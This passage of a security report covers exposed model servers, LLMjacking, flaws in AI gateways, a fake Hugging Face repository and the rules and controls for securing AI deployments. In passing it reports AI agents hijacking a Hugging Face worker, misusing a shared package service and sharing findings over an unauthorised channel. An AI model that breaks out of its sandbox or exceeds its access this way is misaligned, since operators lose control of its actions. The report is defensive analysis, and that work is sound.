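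The safeguards had correctly classified the text as attack code, but they had no reliable information about who was asking or why, and reading more of the same prompts would not have provided it. Meanwhile, the attacking agents were running with OpenAI's equivalent classifiers switched off. A provider could reduce this imbalance by verifying incident responders in advance and giving them different limits, but responders would still have to send the provider the evidence.

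That evidence included stolen credentials, and Hugging Face counted keeping them inside its environment as a second benefit. A criminal running GLM-5.2 would have the same privacy, with no provider to notice the misuse. Hugging Face doesn't regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

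## How models are hosted in practice

Hosting a model on an organisation's own machines keeps prompts private only if outsiders can't reach those machines, and a great many such machines are reachable. Internet scans, decoy servers and incident responders' case files suggest that most documented losses began with a basic lapse, such as a server without a login or a stolen key. This evidence is much less useful for judging whether a full zero-trust architecture would have prevented the losses.

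### How a scan finds a model server

A new installation of Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and its local API doesn't require a login. People can also open it by accident. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that the Docker command in Ollama's instructions makes the server reachable from other machines, and that Docker's traffic bypasses a common Linux firewall tool. The port can therefore stay open even after an administrator uses that tool to block it.

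A scan can collect increasingly strong evidence:

1. It tries port 11434, Ollama's usual one, at each public address.
2. It checks whether the reply is the text "Ollama is running".
3. It requests the list of installed models and what each can do.
4. It sends a prompt and waits for an answer.

According to *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), the first step alone can't confirm an exposed model. The fourth step is the most conclusive, but it uses somebody else's computer without permission, so some researchers stop at the third.

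The largest study is *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS conducted with Censys, a company that scans the whole public internet. The study recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were open at any one time, since 36% appeared only once. About 13% appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at 23,000 hosts.

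More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which in Ollama means only that an installed model can write a request to use a tool. Another program has to carry out the request, and the scan doesn't show whether one is connected or what it can reach. SentinelLABS considers exposed servers with tools the most serious risk in the study, because a stranger could use them to take actions as well as generate text. The share of hosts on which a stranger could do damage through tools is probably much smaller than 48%.

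A scan also reveals little about who owns a server, and a hobbyist's gaming computer can look the same as an insurer's claims system. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the hosts to fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home internet connections, and couldn't classify the network type of another 19%.

### Why the counts disagree

Newer scans give totals from under 8,000 to more than 250,000 exposed servers. Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release*). That total covers many kinds of software, but the workflow tool n8n accounts for more than 40% of it. The security company Rapid7 counted only Ollama servers open to anyone and found 7,675 on 10 November.

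Even two counts of the same thing can differ. A preview of the Censys report gave 183,000 addresses for October 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while the final report gave 164,088 servers. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reports that the same query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, returned 1,139 Ollama hosts in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026, but part of the increase came from better indexing by Shodan. The growth is probably real, since both versions of the Censys figures show a rise of about 60%, but the exact rate is unreliable.

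Estimates of how many servers lack a login vary too. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found an HTTP authentication gate on only 2% of 36,769 AI endpoints. Some of the other 98% may check callers another way, such as with a login page inside the application.

*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a scan by Intruder, which employs the paper's author, Marr, and sells software that looks for exposed systems. Intruder's researchers searched public certificate records for names that suggest AI, such as those beginning "ai." or "llm.", and scanned about a million services. They then sent "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model, and 31% answered. A few of the replies suggested that the servers were being used for real work, including health advice and the management of cloud systems.

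| Software | Exposed to the internet | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, a model server | 5,200+ | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow, for building agents | 300+ | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise, for building agents | 2,650+ | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 12,000+ | 24 | 0.2% |

Open WebUI normally requires users to create an account, while Ollama administrators who want a login have to add one with other software. The products also attract different users, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by that alone. Default settings probably matter more here than administrators' knowledge of security.

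insecurestack puts much of the blame on hosting companies, including Hetzner and Contabo, which promote self-hosted models with guides and one-click templates but don't explain the risks well. Both companies are German, which may help explain why Rapid7 found more open Ollama servers in Germany than in China or the United States.

### Traces of intruders

Rapid7 also looked for signs that strangers had used the servers. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can add a model, whose name then appears in the server's model list. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, had suspicious entries. On 3,091 servers, somebody had left a marker with a name such as "zzvitals-beacon". Another common trace, on 1,817 servers, was a model loaded from a bare IP address. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and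 can make outside connections. An allowlist for outgoing connections would have blocked these fetches.

Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so their owners had apparently not checked their model lists for five months.

These are suspected intrusions, and few may have caused any loss. On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded paths to files such as password lists and cloud settings, which shows that somebody wanted those files but not that they obtained them. Other researchers could have left some of the markers, and some of the servers could be decoys. But an intruder can delete an entry, so a clean list doesn't prove that a server is safe.

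The servers can also give strangers access to paid services. About 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner of one of these servers had signed in, a stranger could have used the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy machines that imitated carelessly configured servers running Ollama, vLLM or the open-source gateway LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of those addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for model lists, version numbers and similar information.

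So most visitors were cataloguing exposed systems, perhaps for somebody else. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that Pillar Security found in the winter of 2025–26, in which three linked groups located exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, one group has since built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

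A decoy measures attackers' interest, not how often real companies lose money. Its results still show that an insurer that opens a model server for just an afternoon should expect someone to find it.

### Stolen keys and the bills they produce

The best-documented financial losses come from LLMjacking, in which a criminal runs models on someone else's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

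Attackers usually start with an API key, a cloud credential or a stolen login session. Some of these come from public code repositories. The attackers use that access to look for more credentials and privileges, then turn on the cloud provider's model services. In several cases, the victim had never activated those services, so a company can suffer this kind of theft without using AI. The attackers then run models for themselves or sell access through gateways that combine many stolen keys.

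Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Mandiant has observed fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These observations are stronger evidence than the earlier figure of over $100,000 a day in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, which was an estimate of what an attack could cost. Mandiant's cases are still skewed towards large losses, because a company that loses $300 is unlikely to hire incident responders, so they can't be used to estimate the average loss.

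*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that shifted almost $1 million of model costs onto a single victim while charging customers about $60 a month for unlimited access. The reseller would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost.

In another case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. A claims department that sends a few thousand requests a day could block this with a simple request limit at the gateway. The defences Sugue lists as recommended include spending caps, quotas for each model, keys that work only for certain models, and phishing-resistant second factors, none of which requires new technology.

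Short-lived credentials would also help, since a token that expires in five minutes is hard to resell as a monthly subscription. But they don't help against a thief who can issue new ones. One attacker kept creating and deleting temporary service accounts to avoid controls, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much damage each account had done. The insurer should therefore restrict permission to create accounts more tightly than permission to use a model, and send an alert whenever someone turns on a model service it hasn't approved.

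### Flaws in model servers and gateways

Software flaws give attackers another way in, even where the operator has set up a login. The serious ones in 2025 and 2026 fall into a few types.

| Type of flaw | Where it appeared | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's commands | SGLang, an inference server | Control of the machine and sight of users' requests |
| Leaking memory | Ollama before version 0.17.1 | Whatever the server held in memory at the time |
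| Gaining extra privileges | Software that routes requests between models | Wider access than the stolen key allowed |
| Malicious add-ons | n8n | Credentials for the systems that n8n connects |

Gateways are especially attractive to attackers because one gateway may hold keys for several model providers. In zero-trust terms, a gateway is a policy enforcement point, so a flaw in it can expose every system behind it. The cloud-security company Wiz set up decoys that recorded attacks on the LiteLLM gateway and on servers that connect models to tools. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), the attackers ran commands, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

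n8n has the same problem, because it stores the credentials for each system it connects, such as a company's databases and shared files. Censys could read the version number of 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. This is a count of old versions, and Censys didn't test whether an attack would work. Some flaws need particular settings, although leaving those out lowers the figure only to 75.9%.

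Keeping up with updates is hard. The median n8n server was 103 releases behind, which is only about four months of updates, and researchers disclosed more than 80 flaws in n8n in about nine months. Marr saw a similar problem with another AI tool, where more than 90% of the installations Intruder sampled had serious known flaws. When the researchers checked again a week later, a new flaw had left all of them vulnerable.

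An organisation can limit who reaches its software even before anyone knows of a flaw to patch. About two-thirds of the exposed n8n servers had no proxy in front of them. If the insurer put its workflow tool behind a proxy that checks each caller, a stranger would have to get past the proxy before trying to exploit a flaw in the tool. This is one of the better practical arguments for zero trust, although it depends on the proxy having fewer flaws than the tool it protects.

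### The fake OpenAI repository

An attacker who can't get into a company's server may instead persuade its staff to download something malicious. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case from May. After OpenAI released its Privacy Filter model, somebody published a copy of the model's Hugging Face page under a similar name. The text was nearly identical, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, except for instructions to download the repository and run a script.

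The script displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. In the background, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without opening a window. The command installed Windows malware that collected saved passwords, login sessions, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository, and inspecting the repository's files alone would not have revealed the malware itself.

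The fake Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Nobody has published a count of real victims. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical script and names based on popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

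A safe file format for weights would not have helped, because users ran the script themselves. Requiring OpenAI's signature on the download would have exposed the copy, as would a company rule that staff take models only from an internal registry.

The script's hidden command failed on Linux, the usual system for production model servers, so the likely victims were people trying out the model on Windows computers. This still threatens production, because a developer's laptop often holds cloud credentials, and an attacker can use a stolen login session to get in without the second factor. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored there.

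### Whether zero trust reduces losses

None of these scans, decoys or case reports compares similar organisations with and without zero trust, so none of them measures its effect.

A survey that covers only organisations with a breach, such as IBM's annual breach-cost study, can't establish whether a lack of access controls makes a breach more likely, because it doesn't measure how many organisations without a breach also lacked them. Suppose such a survey finds that 90 of 100 companies with a breached AI system had no access controls on it. If 90% of the companies without a breach also lacked controls, the controls made no visible difference. If only half of them did, the odds of a breach were nine times as high without controls.

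Such a survey can compare the cost of breaches, but that comparison also has problems. Companies that adopt zero trust tend to have larger security teams and more money, which would lower their losses anyway. They also monitor more closely, so they probably find small breaches that other companies miss. Counting these small breaches makes their breaches look more frequent and lowers their average cost per breach, even if their total losses are no lower.

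The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the sample. A company that has bought one product and a company that checks every request would both answer yes to "Have you adopted zero trust?" The question "Have you had a confirmed or suspected AI incident?" would count all 4,209 of the marked Ollama servers, even if their owners lost nothing. Many security surveys are also sponsored by companies that sell products to fix the problems being surveyed.

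A fairer test would introduce the controls in a random order. A company with 40 offices could move 20, chosen at random, to individual short-lived credentials this year and the rest next year, then compare the two groups' confirmed thefts and fraudulent charges. Serious breaches are rare, so 40 offices might be too few to show a difference. Cyber insurers could study far more cases. They can see a policyholder's exposed AI servers from outside, as Hinton notes, and they know who later files a claim. But their data would mostly measure the effect of leaving a server exposed, and careless companies would differ from careful ones in other ways.

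For now, the case for basic controls rests on how the losses happened. A login would have kept strangers off the open Ollama servers, and a spending cap would have cut off a $100,000 day of charges early. These controls are also part of zero trust, so "the basics" and "zero trust" partly overlap. But a better login page wouldn't have changed what a hijacked worker was allowed to reach in the Hugging Face breach, and the agents' progress depended mostly on that access.

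The record also favours losses that are easy to notice. A stolen key produces a bill and an open server appears in a scan, but these studies would not detect a cloud administrator who copied a model's weights from memory. The absence of such cases gives most organisations a reason to fix their logins first, but it is weak evidence that protected hardware is unnecessary, especially for a laboratory whose weights are worth more to a thief than a month of free model access.

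## Which controls are required, of whom, and at what cost

A company that leaves a model server open to the internet usually breaks no AI law, though it may break data-protection law if the server exposes personal records. The EU and California have security rules for the developers of the largest models. Almost all AI security controls published for other organisations are voluntary.

### The 2024 guidance for organisations that host models

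The usual starting point is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by seven agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where an attack is likely and would do a lot of harm. NSA (2024) announced it as support for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The insurer, with its open-weight model on rented GPUs, is close to the intended audience. The agencies state that their advice doesn't apply to firms that only call a hosted model.

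The agencies advise deployers to assume that a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred". They recommend running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, meaning ones stripped of features and permissions they don't need, behind firewalls with allow lists. Some of their other advice is more specific to AI:

- Inspect an imported model in a separate development zone before it runs on the company's own systems.
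- Require two people to approve access to the weights, and keep the decryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built for that purpose.
- Return only the data that a task needs. The theft of a layer of OpenAI's models for under $20 depended on extra detail in the answers.
- Have a way to cut all incoming connections to the model at once in a major incident.
- Repeat the full set of tests whenever the model's version changes, and be ready to return to the old version.

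In 2024 the agencies focused mainly on protecting the model, but by October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA were also concerned with containing it. They tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Their ten voluntary practices include single-use infrastructure, communication between agents only through intended channels, and network access through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. They also want operators to decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and to enforce those decisions automatically in software.

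A deployer could follow the 2024 guidance closely and still repeat OpenAI's July mistake, because a hardened container and a firewall allow list don't rule out a package service that every sandbox can write to. The October practices address this gap. They also ask operators to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, which OpenAI didn't finish doing when it restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

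### NIST's unfinished drafts

Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so several existing projects have new names, including NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for everyone else. An overlay selects the controls that matter most for one kind of system and explains how to apply them.

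NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. It aimed to publish the first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, the newest document on the project's page was still the outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a program that scores claims for fraud. Other overlays would cover the insurer's language model and its agent, but the page lists no drafts of them.

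*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a broader draft, is at a similar stage. It bases its advice on the results an organisation should achieve in securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and it leaves the choice of technology open. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the text in April and May. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but in November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments". The finished profile will be voluntary.

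NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", co-wrote the October practices for agents. Earlier in the year, it had asked for comments on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents create new threats, that these concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and promotion of standards. The summary sets no requirements, but the responses will feed into voluntary guidelines, according to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*.

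An insurer looking for finished US guidance on agents can therefore use the October practices, but these are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. The insurer will have to judge for itself which practices suit a simpler agent, such as one that adds up invoices.

### What EU and California law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the duty, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

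The Act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must write down which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

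California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law lets the developer choose its own controls but requires it to follow its published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

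OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both sets of rules. OpenAI commits to protecting unreleased weights with encryption, multifactor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. It runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default, screens its staff, and has outsiders test its defences. It will reassess the framework at least once a year.

These commitments fit the zero-trust approach well, but most get only a sentence or two, so they are hard for an outsider to check. The phrase "restricted egress by default" would describe OpenAI's sandbox before the July incident about as well as its replacement. Published frameworks are better for holding a company to a general approach than for finding the flaw in a particular network.

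The insurer has none of these duties. Its base model's weights are already public, and under the Commission's guidelines a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The AI Act has separate cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, which include those that set prices for life and health insurance. A tool that summarises kitchen flood claims is probably outside this category. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

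Older, more general laws do bind the insurer. Data-protection law in the UK and the EU requires security appropriate to the risk, and lets an organisation take cost into account. Insurers in the EU must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology risks and suppliers. Both apply to the claims database whether or not a model reads it.

### RAND's five security levels

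Neither the EU nor California specifies how strong an attacker a developer must be able to resist. The most common scale for this is the set of five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer that meets a given level should probably be able to stop the kind of attacker listed beside it.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
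| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that a company couldn't reach level 5 without help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force has since been drafting more detailed requirements for that level. Starting early makes sense because a developer can't easily redesign a data centre after building it. The protections Anthropic activated in May 2025, including its bandwidth limits, were not meant to stop the most capable states.

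The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a developer could meet level 4 and still run an agent that emails customers' records to a stranger. The resource estimates date from 2024, before anyone had seen about 1,200 agents share their discoveries over an unauthorised channel in a single week. A small group of criminals with enough computing power may now be able to do work that used to need ten professionals. If so, a developer that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it with the same defences.

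### Strict controls for everyone, or controls that match the risk

Some security engineers would apply the same strict controls to every AI system. Their best argument is that intruders often enter through an unimportant system. The worker that OpenAI's agents hijacked at Hugging Face only opened datasets, and the first misuse of OpenAI's package service came from an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet. A risk assessment could easily have put both in the lowest category. Assessments also go out of date, because a harmless summariser stops being harmless once somebody connects it to a payment system. The NSA and its partners warn that leaving out measures against relevant attacks creates significant gaps.

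In the same guidance, however, they tell organisations to adapt the advice to their own uses and threats. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a Washington think tank paper, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) worry that excessive caution could stall the adoption of agents, or that agents could run unchecked until there is a breach. Strict rules can also drive staff to public chatbots.

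US bank supervisors have chosen to scale controls to risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gives examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with illustrative risk tiers for AI systems and agents. The OCC doesn't supervise insurers, but the method would suit them too, since a wrong payment calls for different safeguards than a poorly written summary.

The EU and California also scale their rules, but by the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to what a deployed system can do. A small open model that can approve payments could cost the insurer more than a frontier model that only drafts letters. Training compute is a better guide to how much a thief would want the weights and how dangerous the model could be if misused, so it makes more sense as a test for developers than for deployers.

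The argument for uniform rules is strongest for controls that stop an intruder from moving between systems. Every system, however minor, should have its own credentials, no network access that it doesn't need, and somebody who can shut it down. Most of this is cheap. Beyond that minimum, an organisation should decide separately how heavily to protect the weights, based on their value, and how much sandboxing, approval and monitoring to require, based on the agent's power to act. If the insurer later lets its agent pay claims, it should add approvals and spending limits, but it has no new reason to buy protected hardware for the model.

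### Money and staff

The hardware for these controls may cost the insurer much less than the staff. As a rough example, renting eight GPUs for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000. Running them in confidential mode and reserving 15 to 25% more capacity to compensate would add $32,000 to $53,000.

Now suppose the insurer wants someone to respond to alerts at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five to cover holidays. At $150,000 a year each, including overheads, five people would cost $750,000, more than three times the cost of the insurer's GPUs. Few insurers would spend this much on a tool that summarises claims. They could share an existing security team or pay an outside monitoring company, and set the agent to stop automatically when nobody is on duty. Stopping it at night would disrupt little work if the claims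 handlers only work during the day.

A firm that calls a hosted model needs to buy far less. An engineer may need a few days to set up separate keys, spending caps and a request limit, plus some time each month to review who still needs access. At the other extreme, a developer that spends $100 million on computing for research would need to spend about $20 million more to monitor that computing as heavily as OpenAI does.

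### Delays

Automatic checks add little to the time users wait, but human approvals add a lot. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls for one complicated claim, with a model response before each, and the identity check, proxy and log together add 50 milliseconds to every call. The checks take two seconds in total. If each model response takes between half a second and three seconds, the responses take 20 seconds to two minutes in total. A single human approval that takes two minutes adds at least as much delay as all the model's responses combined.

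The insurer can therefore afford to check every call automatically, and should save human approval for actions such as payments.

### When the gateway or policy service fails

Zero trust puts a gateway and a policy decision point in the path of every request, so an outage in either can stop the whole service. NIST's zero-trust standard lists an outage or takeover of the decision point among the threats.

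The effect grows with the number of services a request depends on. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a request needs four such services (the gateway, the policy service, the authorisation server and the model) and they fail independently, all four are working only 99.6% of the time, which means about 35 hours of outage a year.

Running two copies of the gateway protects well against hardware failures. If each copy is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together for only about half a minute a year. But a mistaken policy update affects both copies at once, and an attacker who knows a flaw in their software can exploit it in both. The insurer should test each policy change on a small share of traffic first and keep the previous version ready. It should also avoid storing every provider's key in one gateway.

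Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when the policy service doesn't respond. Blocking all requests is safest, and OpenAI chose this for Control Room. For the insurer, a reasonable compromise is to block payments immediately but let handlers keep reading claims they already have permission to read until their short-lived tokens expire. Allowing all requests during an outage would give an attacker a good reason to cause one.

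The key broker needs similar planning if the insurer keeps it in its own office. During a power cut there, servers that are already running would keep working, but new ones couldn't get the key to decrypt the weights. A home insurer is most likely to need extra servers the morning after a storm, when its office is also most likely to be without power. A second broker in another city would solve this, but the insurer would have to secure that machine too.

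### Controls for three deployers

Much of the baseline below comes from RAND, which has separate lists of controls for products offered to customers and for AI used inside an organisation. The first list includes a unique token for each application. The second includes restricting a language model's access to internal services, partly so that nobody can use the model to send requests to systems they can't reach themselves.

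Hardware-protected memory is harder to classify. RAND includes it in a general summary of key controls for running AI, but it appears in neither of the detailed lists. Anthropic reserves it for the highest of its three tiers. In the table, it counts as an extra control against state-level attackers. The insurer might still want this protection if it distrusts its cloud company.

"Agents" marks an addition for agents, and "State-level" marks one against state-level attackers. "Provider" means the company hosting the model has to supply the control, so the customer should ask about it before signing a contract. A dash means the cost is hard to justify for that deployer.

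| Control | Firm calling a hosted model | Insurer hosting open weights | Frontier developer | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate token for each application, with minimal privileges | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | RAND |
| Phishing-resistant second factor at login | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | NSA |
| Monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | RAND |
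| Firewalls and gateways in front of the organisation's own AI services | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | RAND |
| Inspection and signature checks for imported models | Provider | Baseline | Baseline | NSA |
| Hardened containers or virtual machines for model servers | Provider | Baseline | Baseline | NSA |
| Encrypted weights, with approval by two people for access | Provider | Baseline for fine-tuned weights | Baseline | NSA, OpenAI |
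| Limits on which internal services the model can reach | Agents | Agents | Agents | RAND |
| Network allowlist and monitored gateway for agents' traffic | Agents | Agents | Agents | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| A new, single-use environment for each agent's job | Agents, if the firm runs their code | Agents | Agents | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Rapid shutdown of agents, with regular drills | Agents | Agents | Agents | NIST, NSA and CISA |
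| Isolated weight storage, protected against side-channel attacks | – | – | State-level | NSA |
| Hardware-protected memory while the model runs | – | – | State-level | RAND |
| Protection against physical attacks on the servers | – | – | State-level | RAND's security levels 4 and 5 |
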